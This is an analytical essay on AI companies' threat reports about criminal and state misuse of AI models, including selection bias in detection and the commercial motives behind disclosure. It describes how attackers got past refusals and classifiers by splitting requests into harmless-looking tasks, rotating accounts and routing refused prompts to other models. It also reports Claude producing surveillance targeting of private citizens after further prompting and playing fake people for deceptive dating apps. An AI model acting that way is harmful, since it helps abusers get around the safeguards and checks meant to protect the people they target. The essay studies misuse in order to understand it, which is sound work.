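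All three actors kept going, which shows determination. But the malware developer and the group linked to China did so with more help from the same model, so their cases show how attackers get around refusals, not how they would manage without AI. An actor who gave up on AI and finished the job by hand would be much more informative, but the provider would usually lose sight of that actor once they stopped using its model.

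Underground prices for stolen AI accounts offer some indirect evidence of how much AI helps criminals. They more than doubled in 2026, according to the National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Buyers evidently expect some benefit, but prices can also rise because companies close more accounts and leave fewer for sale, and some buyers may just want cheap AI for ordinary work. Even if only criminal demand set the price, it would measure what access was worth to the criminals, which can be very different from the harm they did with it.

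### Switching to another model

An actor who loses access to one model can often use another. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to an actor it had banned the year before, so losing those ChatGPT accounts apparently didn't end the actor's use of AI. OpenAI also found Chinese-speaking hackers asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, February 2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different points in one operation.

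Some attackers design their operations so they can switch between AI models. The hacktivist behind GTG-50029 had agents check findings from several AI models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed criminal server, found by Google, that was connected to several leading commercial models and to others running locally. APT28's malware used Qwen, an open-weight model. ITPro reported that another group linked to China, which was attacking American medical facilities, ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. No AI company could have cut off that group's access to the model by closing an account.

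As in the extortion example, AI as a whole may therefore have added far more to the hacktivist's campaign than Claude added over the next-best model. Suppose the hacktivist would have breached two targets with no AI, 13 with the next-best model and 14 with Claude. Cutting off the hacktivist's access to Claude on the first day would have prevented only one breach, plus any that the hacktivist lost the chance to make while setting up the replacement.

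The uplift from a single company's model isn't always close to zero, because models differ. GTG-50020 tried and failed to reach an unreleased version of Claude in more than a dozen ways, which it probably wouldn't have done if any model would do. Anthropic also caught a fraudulent reseller that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Knowing how many of those customers noticed would help show how interchangeable the models are.

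Switching also means a provider can find traces of AI in attacks that didn't use its own model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. It didn't think Gemini was involved, but it inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score.

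### Efficiency or new ability

The companies have drawn different conclusions about whether AI only makes attackers more efficient or also gives them new abilities. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. The Chinese-speaking hackers it described mostly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", such as better phishing emails and quicker debugging. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise reported productivity gains, and had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

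Anthropic made a much stronger claim in September 2026, writing that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. But it acknowledged that the hacking operations in its report used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique.

The companies mean different things by a new ability, so these statements conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI asked whether attackers could have found the same help in public sources. Most hacking knowledge is public in some form, so this test would miss a person who could not have used it alone. Anthropic's claim is about that person, who may gain an ability that is new to them even though others already have it. Google looked for a change in the overall threat, which is a much stricter test because one criminal can become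 far more dangerous without causing such a change.

The WordPress flaw was undocumented, and a Chinese-speaking group labelled GTG-10007 used agents to find more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in network equipment in one month. In its concession about novelty, Anthropic presumably meant that these were new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. They can still let attackers into systems that their owners have kept up to date. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but AI may not have turned them into experts, because one had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

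Some of the difference also reflects real change over time. The hackers in OpenAI's 2025 report mainly asked a chatbot for code and text, whereas most of those in Anthropic's 2026 report used agents to carry out or coordinate the attacks. Google's reports changed over the same period. The zero-day exploit it disclosed in May let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group argued that conventional testing tools look for crashes and similar faults and tend to miss this sort of mistake in a program's logic, while language models are good at spotting it. That is a reason to think the older tools would have missed the flaw, but a skilled person reading the code might have found it without AI.

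In September, Google described a criminal who used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials, all in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the operation's speed and independence mattered more than its technique. They had not seen attackers fully automate the discovery and use of zero-day flaws.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, describes a system found on an exposed server. The system compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it without a human. It attacked flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, so its victims were those who had not yet installed the update. Still, according to Markovic, Google wrote that "the mechanics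 of the intrusions remain the same" and described speed and scale as the new problem.

Google has therefore moved towards Anthropic's view of how much work agents can do, and both companies still describe the attackers' methods as familiar. By late 2026 there is strong evidence, from more than one company, that AI saves attackers a great deal of effort. The evidence that AI lets particular people do what they otherwise couldn't is weaker, because it depends on assumptions about their skills, which nobody measured.

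### Whether cheaper labour is enough

A large enough saving of effort amounts to a new ability. Someone with a month to spare can't finish a job that would take five years, even if they know how to do every step. So the finding that AI only makes attackers more efficient isn't reassuring in itself.

Anthropic's economic case for concern is that AI reduces the labour and skill each attack requires but leaves the potential payoff about the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. As an invented example, suppose each attempted break-in costs a criminal $20,000 in skilled labour without AI and $1,000 with it, while the methods and success rate stay the same.

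| Type of target | Number of targets | Average takings per attempt | Profitable without AI? | Profitable with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 2,000 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Small | 50,000 | $500 | No | No |

With AI, criminals' attempts rise from 100 to 2,100 and their takings from $10 million to $30 million. If the cost then fell to $400, the small targets would become profitable too, and the totals would rise to 52,100 attempts and $55 million. Cheaper labour alone can multiply the harm, but takings rise much more slowly than attempts because the extra victims have less to steal. Victims' losses could grow faster than criminals' takings, since even a small company has to pay for repairs and loses business.

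Speed can also raise the success rate. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable websites install a security update each week. An attacker who needs two weeks to turn the update into a working attack will find a quarter of the sites still vulnerable. One who needs a few hours will find nearly all of them vulnerable, about four times as many.

Several things limit these gains. Anthropic found that people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. If that work takes a tenth of the original labour, a criminal can handle at most ten times as many victims, however fast the agents become. Markovic reported that current attack frameworks give up stealth for speed, leaving traces that make the attacks easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits also don't work, though they still waste defenders' time.

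The gains also depend on whether a shortage of labour was limiting the attacker. An extortionist who will rob anyone can use almost unlimited cheap labour. A spy service that wants one ministry's mail gains little from a thousand easier victims, so to help much, AI would have to improve its chances against that ministry. Anthropic noted that a human had directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

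## Which cases are detected and published

Published cases may be a poor guide to misuse in general, even when they are accurate and the AI made a real difference. Readers hear of an operation only if it used a model that somebody monitors, the provider noticed it, investigators could work out what was going on, the company could describe it safely, and someone there thought it worth describing. Each of these conditions excludes some kinds of operation more than others, so the published cases differ systematically from the rest, which is known as a selection effect.

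### From an operation to a published case

Company reports miss operations that never use a monitored model. An actor who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record in any AI company's logs, and people with a lot to lose and the skill to run a model themselves have the most reason to do this. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, concludes that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. This is plausible, but the data may not understate uplift, because capable attackers can also do more without AI.

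On a monitored model, the provider is more likely to notice an operation if it looks malicious. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report, but the company's safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into small web-development tasks. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy restricted European goods through other countries. This kind of misuse is especially hard to spot because requesting quotes and searching for suppliers look like ordinary office work.

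Providers are also more likely to detect operations in which AI did a large share of the work. An agent that attacks networks for a month sends thousands of requests, any of which might set off a detector, while somebody who asks one good question and does the rest by hand sends only one. Readers who go by the published cases will therefore tend to overestimate how heavily attackers rely on AI, and they will miss some cases in which a single answer was decisive.

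Investigators need enough material to reconstruct an operation before they can report it. An account that an automatic system closes after a few messages rarely provides enough, so beginners who fail early and experienced people who leave quickly both tend to be missing from published reports. Closing accounts also cuts short the operations that are reported. Anthropic stopped several propaganda campaigns before they could build an audience, so these case studies show less harm than the campaigns might have done undetected.

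Some cases are too sensitive to publish in full, or at all. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and some of the scientific details in its biology cases, partly because exposure could hurt working scientists who may not have intended any harm. A company may also stay silent to protect a victim, a police investigation or its own detection methods. As a result, some of the most dangerous technical cases are probably never published, and the sensitive cases that are published are often too vague for outsiders to check.

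Finally, companies leave out routine misuse, whatever their motives for choosing cases, which is why Anthropic warned that its September cases "aren't typical misuse". Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, indicates how unusual such cases are. It analysed 793 actors whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude in hacking. Fewer than 1 percent had a risk rating of high or critical. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques for which they sought AI help were rare, meaning that at most one known hacking tool used them. GTG-1002, which was the subject of its own report, had the maximum score.

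### What providers can't see

Even when an actor uses a monitored model, the provider may see very little. Like the hacktivist behind GTG-50029, criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters hid behind a legitimate customer. They ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen access key. Resellers cause a similar problem by opening accounts and selling access to people the provider can't identify. One reseller in Anthropic's September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The case study covers the work of only one of those customers.

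The number of accounts can therefore be lower than the number of people using them, but it can also be higher, as when a single propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic discovered the platform after its safety classifier (an automatic filter) blocked a request that would normally have gone through it. The company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

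The same platform used more permissive models for biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Its developer set up a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic's records could therefore contain the harmless parts of a project while another company handled the worrying parts. Anyone who relied on those records would underestimate both the danger of the project and how much AI had contributed to it.

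OpenAI has had the same difficulty. In October 2025 it said it was increasingly finding actors who used several models, and described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. In June 2025 it had called itself only one part of the AI world and welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic for giving a more complete view of threats.

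Reading several companies' reports together helps reveal misuse that moves between their services, but it shows little about models that people run privately. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build software for a national surveillance system that relied on local models. Anthropic ended the consultant's access, but the system had already been deployed, and no AI company can monitor how people use the models inside it.

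Anthropic once saw some of a competitor's traffic by accident. It discovered that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period. Anthropic judged that one user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This user, who believed Kimi was answering, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic published only examples from this traffic, not the share of requests that involved misuse. That share would be unusually informative, because these users hadn't chosen either to use Claude or to avoid it.

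Safeguards also affect which models appear in the reports. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model. One virus researcher worked entirely with the weakest class because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on stronger models. Safeguards may have prevented misuse of the best models, actors may have avoided those models, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Whatever the reason, the published cases mostly show what people did with less capable models, so they are weak evidence about what someone could do with the best ones if the safeguards failed.

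### Careless actors and dramatic cases

Careless actors are more likely to be detected. People working for three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group that had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) connected other accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram.

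In biology, Anthropic thinks that open malicious intent often indicates an actor who isn't very sophisticated, since sophisticated actors can make their requests look beneficial. Providers do catch some capable groups, such as the Russian spies of GTG-20006. They also receive tips from outside. Researchers who track the Wagner Group alerted Anthropic to the Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to the discovery of a political campaign in Kenya. But people can only report operations they have noticed, so tips also tend to miss the best-hidden ones.

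Detection favours cases with careless actors, while publication favours dramatic ones. These biases distort different things, so they shouldn't be expected to cancel out. For example, with invented numbers, providers might detect half of careless operations and 5 percent of careful ones, then publish 20 percent of the serious operations they detect and 1 percent of the minor ones.

| Type of operation | Total | Detected | Published |
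|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and minor | 600 | 300 | 3 |
| Careless and serious | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Careful and minor | 200 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Careful and serious | 100 | 5 | 1 |

Serious operations make up 20 percent of all operations but 78 percent of the published cases. Careful operations make up 30 percent of all operations but 8 percent of the published cases. Readers would therefore think that misuse was more serious than it is and that the people behind it were clumsier than they are. They would also see ten careless serious operations for every careful serious one, although the two are equally common.

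Leaving out careful actors could bias estimates of uplift in either direction. The average uplift will look too large if these actors are mostly experts who would have managed without AI, and too small if they get more out of a model because they know what to ask.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Aggregate studies can reduce the bias towards dramatic cases by including dull ones. Guru and colleagues did this with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was still selective, because it included only accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found, and that had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The study recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. It doesn't give the total number of accounts banned for hacking, so readers can't tell what share the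 832 represent.

Each account's risk score, out of 100, was the sum of three parts:

- up to 35 points for the threat posed by the actor, including clear intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection
- up to 35 for the model's capacity to enable the requested harm and the riskiness of the product used to reach it
- up to 30 for actual or potential impact

Claude graded the actors' technical skill from their prompts and tool use. Traditional risk formulas multiply factors such as skill, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so they could also detect incomplete threats, such as a beginner who had accidentally built a self-spreading attack.

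This score is a reasonable way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare what an actor did with AI to what the same actor could have done without it. It also gives attackers extra points for technical skill, though skilled attackers probably depend less on AI. Those points had little effect on the rankings. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 accounts correlated with the old one at 0.96.

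Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3 percent) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised system to others in the same network. These are shares of the sample, not of hackers in general or of hackers who use Claude. The selection of the sample may also have inflated the 67.3 percent figure, because requests for malware are comparatively easy to detect and to match to a known technique.

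The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues took this to suggest that AI was making it easier for attackers to carry out increasingly sophisticated operations. Nearly all of the increase must have been from low to medium risk, since Verizon found so few high or critical ratings in almost the same data.

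Risk ratings jumped, but other measures changed much less. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The use of AI to find user accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9 percent and its use for automated data theft rose 6.2 percent, while its use to develop malware and other tools fell 12 percent. These shifts support the idea that attackers were using AI more for work inside victims' networks.

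### How much better detection could explain

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. To see how much detection would have had to improve to explain all of it, suppose that attackers didn't change and that 10,000 accounts were misusing Claude for hacking in each half of the year. In the table, "higher-risk" means medium risk or above.

| | First half | Second half |
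|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk accounts active | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Share that Anthropic catches | 10% | 26% |
| Higher-risk accounts in the sample | 330 | 858 |
| Low-risk accounts active | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Share that Anthropic catches | 10% | 10% |
| Low-risk accounts in the sample | 670 | 670 |
| Higher-risk share of the sample | 33% | 56% |

The number of accounts and the 10 percent are invented, but the size of the improvement needed doesn't depend on them. It follows from the odds, meaning the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one:

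odds in the sample = odds among all misusers × (detection rate for higher-risk accounts / detection rate for low-risk accounts)

The odds that an account in the sample was higher-risk rose from 0.49 (33/67) to 1.27 (56/44), a factor of about 2.6. (The less heavily rounded shares, 33.5 and 56.1 percent, give 2.5.) If Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, rose by about that factor, the sample would show the whole rise even if the attackers had not changed.

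The factor of about 2.6 covers every step into the sample, so detection alone wouldn't have to improve that much. The factor would be the same if higher-risk accounts became 1.6 times more likely, relative to low-risk ones, to trigger an investigation and 1.6 times more likely to leave enough detail for the study. The second change might happen if automatic systems began to close low-risk accounts sooner, before they had left much of a record.

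Outsiders don't know how much the detection rates changed. If Anthropic was equally likely to catch both groups at first and then became 1.5 times as likely to catch higher-risk accounts, the true share of higher-risk accounts would have risen from 33 to about 46 percent, and a real change among attackers would account for roughly half of the reported increase. If higher-risk actors instead became better at hiding or moved to open-weight models, the real increase was larger than the study found.

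Changes in detection can also raise risk scores. According to Verizon, Anthropic's scores took account of how often an account had set off a detector. If Anthropic added detectors during the year, the same behaviour would set off more of them and could receive a higher score. Even a small general rise in scores could have moved many accounts from low to medium risk.

The ratings also give more points for using agentic coding tools such as Claude Code than for using the chatbot. Scores could therefore rise because attackers switched to those tools, even if they asked for the same help as before. This effect probably wasn't large, since Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chatbot and people who used only the coding tools.

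Even a real change among Claude's users would not show that attackers in general had become more dangerous. Some higher-risk hackers may have moved to Claude from other models, perhaps because they liked its coding tools. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing, but bans would increase with Claude's popularity and Anthropic's investigative effort even if the number of hackers stayed the same.

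Later studies may have more trouble separating these explanations. Anthropic has expanded its detectors to look for behaviour associated with high risk scores, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the company now requires queries to Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Both precautions could increase the share of high-risk accounts in the next sample.

### Data that would separate the explanations

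Anthropic could publish the number of accounts it banned for hacking in each half of the year, how it found them and why it left some out of the study. If the rise was just as steep among accounts found through outside tips, better detectors would be a less likely explanation. If Anthropic still has the records from both periods, it could also run the same detectors and scoring method on all of them. That would remove the effect of changes in its tools, but not the effect of changes in how well attackers hid.

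Test accounts would measure detection more directly. Each month, staff could use them to pose as low-risk and higher-risk attackers and count how many of each the safeguards caught. This would give the ratio of detection rates in the formula above, as long as the staff behaved as cautiously as real attackers.

Reviewing a random sample of accounts would show what the detectors miss and supply the missing denominator. Misuse is presumably rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one account in 10,000 was being used for hacking, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten such accounts. Reviewers could review fewer accounts if they sampled more heavily from those used for computer-security work and adjusted the results for this.

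Anthropic has already done a similar search in biology, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating this search regularly under the same rules would give a more reliable trend than a series of selected cases, but would still miss researchers who had hidden their affiliations.

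Data from other companies could test whether higher-risk attackers had moved to Claude. If OpenAI and Google scored their banned accounts the same way and found a similar rise over the same months, that explanation would be much less likely.

Breach records provide a check that doesn't depend on AI companies' detectors. Verizon found that phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into networks in Anthropic's data, but phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's own records had barely changed in several years. Verizon thought this might mean AI wasn't making phishing more successful against the organisations Verizon covers. But phishing's share could also stay level if AI helped attackers equally with every method, so the number of successful attacks of each kind would be more useful than each kind's share.

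## Why companies disclose, and how that shapes the reports

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether and when to publish a case of misuse, and what to stress. Because they also sell the models, critics often dismiss their threat reports as marketing. The companies do have commercial motives to publish, but these motives conflict with one another, and the companies also have strong reasons to say nothing.

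### What companies gain and risk by publishing

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to help other developers recognise similar abuse, give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats, and strengthen collective defences. Publication may also deter some people from misusing a model by reminding them that investigators can read their prompts. A company could share many of these warnings privately, as Anthropic did with the technical traces of GTG-1002, but only with organisations it already works with.

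Companies also have commercial reasons to disclose. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, strongly defends the reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, but adds, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Forrester argues that a lack of trust keeps businesses from adopting AI. A threat report reassures them that the vendor detected the abuse, stopped it and added safeguards. It also shows policymakers that the company can regulate itself. A case in which Claude did the work of a whole team advertises Claude's abilities to legitimate customers.

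Threat reports can also help a company argue for the rules it wants by providing vivid examples of misuse. In October 2026 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared a draft AI safety bill with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and attacks the draft.

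Companies also have reasons to withhold detail. A detailed case study shows the public that the company's product helped a criminal, and it could give a victim's lawyer a written account of what the company knew. It can also expose victims who want privacy and show other attackers what led to someone's detection. Anthropic's report shows some of this caution. It identifies many victims only by type, such as "an airline", and states more than once that attackers stole access keys from Anthropic's customers and never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

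Many AI companies seem to prefer not to disclose misuse. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. They found that 36 percent had no policy for such reports, and only 18 percent mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, usually excluded them. Accepting reports of flaws is different from publishing cases of misuse, but a company that doesn't accept such reports seems unlikely to publish many cases.

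### Testing the charge that it is marketing

After the September report came out, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs) described accusations that AI companies were causing panic to show how powerful their models were. One social media user complained that Anthropic was again saying things nobody could verify. In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) had reported a similar complaint over Anthropic's warnings about its own models, and described the company as presenting itself as the only one people could trust.

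A better argument for these complaints is that a company can benefit from a case study whether the operation succeeds or fails. A success shows how capable the model is, and a failure shows how well the safeguards work. The company could therefore publish only true accounts and still leave readers with a false picture.

Forrester replies that only the providers can see this activity, so the public would know less without their reports. It also points out that security vendors rarely reveal their own breaches unless forced, and warns that defenders who dismiss the reports as hype will miss useful intelligence. Forrester sells advice to the security teams it is addressing, but its point about visibility is hard to dispute. That point is a good reason to want the reports, but not to accept the companies' conclusions.

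Anthropic's report contains many facts that embarrass the company, which suggests that such reports are not only advertisements. Claude refused a Chinese police academic's request for a report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. A network of deceptive dating apps used Claude to chat as fake people, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of these exchanges, Claude's own reasoning had identified the harm, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

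The dating-app admission is strong evidence of candour, because it is hard to see how it would help sell anything. Two other admissions are more convenient for Anthropic, because they also make its newest product look good. Anthropic reported that a bird-flu researcher had used its weakest models for weeks, and it cited the case as evidence that the safeguards on its best models worked. It also reported that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

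Anthropic and OpenAI also report operations that failed or hardly used AI, which a company advertising its models' power would probably leave out. Weapons engineers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic wrote that most of the propaganda it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and OpenAI judged in August 2026 that a Russian campaign had reached "relatively small audiences".

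OpenAI's October 2026 report describes an influence operation that succeeded. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used OpenAI's models to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using the models to create campaign material. Antoniuk adds that much of the output of the campaign's fake research centre appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

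OpenAI played down ChatGPT's role in an unusually successful propaganda campaign, which counts against the idea that companies always exaggerate what AI did. But playing it down also protects OpenAI from blame for the campaign, so the company may have had little to lose by admitting that its tool mattered little. Reports of failed operations are also ambiguous, because a company that wants to look vigilant can present a failed operation as one it stopped in time.

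### Recommendations that suit the company

The charge that these reports are marketing is more convincing when applied to what companies recommend. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users. It also argued that safe access requires checks on users' institutions and some retention of user data. Elsewhere it advised customers to buy AI access only through authorised channels, which would protect them from thieves and also protect Anthropic's sales.

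These measures lose Anthropic some customers, because trusted-user programmes turn some away and data retention puts off others who want privacy. But a company that already has such measures would lose fewer customers to its competitors if every developer had to adopt them. The recommendations can therefore be both sensible and self-serving, and a reader has to judge them on evidence about whether they work. A proposal that hurt the publisher's business more than its competitors' would be better evidence that the publisher wasn't acting out of self-interest.

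Regional restrictions affect which biology cases appear in the reports. Anthropic banned two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins because they used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service. It did not assert that either intended harm, and its biological safety filter had let most of their work through by design. If they had lived in a supported country, Anthropic might never have presented their work as misuse.

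Distillation is another area where public and private interests overlap. Anthropic lists it beside hacking, fraud and weapons as an area of harm, although the most obvious victim is Anthropic. It counted more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign it attributed to Alibaba. A competitor that copies Claude's abilities cheaply can take Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic also makes the safety argument that the copy lacks Claude's safeguards. OpenAI has the same commercial problem and also treats distillation as a security matter. Its *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 on a coordinated distillation campaign.

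Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in this part of its report but did not name the American lab that Zhipu had turned to. It may have been protecting a fellow victim, and in other cases it had told affected companies privately. Still, readers learn much more about misconduct by Anthropic's Chinese rivals than about weaknesses at its American ones.

### Similar evidence, different emphasis

If commercial interests shape the reports, companies in different positions should describe similar evidence differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do. OpenAI introduced its February 2026 case studies by stressing that threat actors typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic wrote in September that AI let poorly resourced propagandists work "at a scale well beyond what they could accomplish alone". Both companies sell general-purpose models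 to similar customers, so a desire to sell AI can't by itself explain the difference. They may have seen different operations, or Anthropic may be more willing to emphasise danger because it presents itself as the safety-minded company.

Verizon's analysis of banned Claude accounts makes a fairer comparison, because it used almost the same data as Anthropic's study and Verizon does not develop Claude. Anthropic emphasized the rise in risk scores, while Verizon emphasized how few accounts scored high. Both can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's version would probably be more alarmed.

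### How much a motive should change a reader's mind

A company can have a selfish reason to publish something true. A motive matters when it would lead the company to make the same claim whether or not the claim was true. As an invented example, suppose a reader first thinks that AI's role in an operation was equally likely to be large or modest. The table compares a company that benefits from stressing AI with an author who has nothing to gain.

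| What the reader sees | How often this happens if the role was large | How often this happens if it was modest | Reader's new estimate that it was large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested author stresses AI | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| The company stresses AI | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| The company plays AI down | 5% | 40% | 11% |

The estimate in the last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The company's emphasis on AI should raise the reader's estimate only from 50 to 61 percent, because the company would often stress AI anyway. Playing AI down goes against the company's inclination, so it should change the estimate much more. If the company instead feared blame for the operation, the incentives would reverse, and playing AI down would be less informative than stressing it.

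Specific facts in these reports are more reliable than emphatic language. If a company invents a victim or a server address, an employee, a partner or another investigator may expose it, but an exaggerated description is harder to disprove. Readers can therefore give more weight to Anthropic's statement that an attacker got inside at least 14 organisations than to its claim that AI had "collapsed" the gap between states and individuals.

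Timing is weak evidence for similar reasons. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, noted that Anthropic released its September report days before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Trent saw this as part of a long pattern of using fear as marketing. The timing may have been deliberate, but that wouldn't make the cases false, and Microsoft had already described one of the operations in July. The report's date also doesn't show that misuse surged in September, since the cases went back to the previous December. The number of reports is no better a guide, because OpenAI's shorter reports in 2026 could lead to more announcements even if it found no more operations.

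### What companies tell investors

Voluntary reports can also be compared with disclosures required by law. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these disclosures cover harm from AI.

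Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent).

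The gap depended on who was harmed. Filings covered the risk type in 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The study's fraud and manipulation category is close to what threat reports cover, because most of its incidents involved someone misusing a system. In 42 percent of the category's incidents, the company never disclosed the risk type. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the harm in such cases falls on the victims of the scam and rarely reaches the company, partly because platforms have broad protection from liability for what others post.

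Companies write filings for investors, and a small incident at a very large company may not matter to them. A company may also have described an incident elsewhere, such as in a blog post. These results therefore don't show that companies hid half of their incidents. The undisclosed share also fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. The matched sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because it includes only companies registered with the SEC, and the databases miss incidents that never reached the press.

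But the study shows that compulsory disclosure can be very uninformative. A single general sentence about AI errors could count as disclosing a risk. In 88 percent of incidents where the company had already disclosed the right type of risk, it afterwards left the relevant passage unchanged or made a change that added nothing about the risk. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Filings follow a fixed schedule but seldom describe what happened, while threat reports are far more detailed but cover only the cases the company chooses.

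### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on AI safety come closer to requiring reports of misuse, but they cover only serious incidents and send the reports to officials. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, and misuse can cause any of these. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these reports go to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the duty on high-risk systems may not yet bind most providers.

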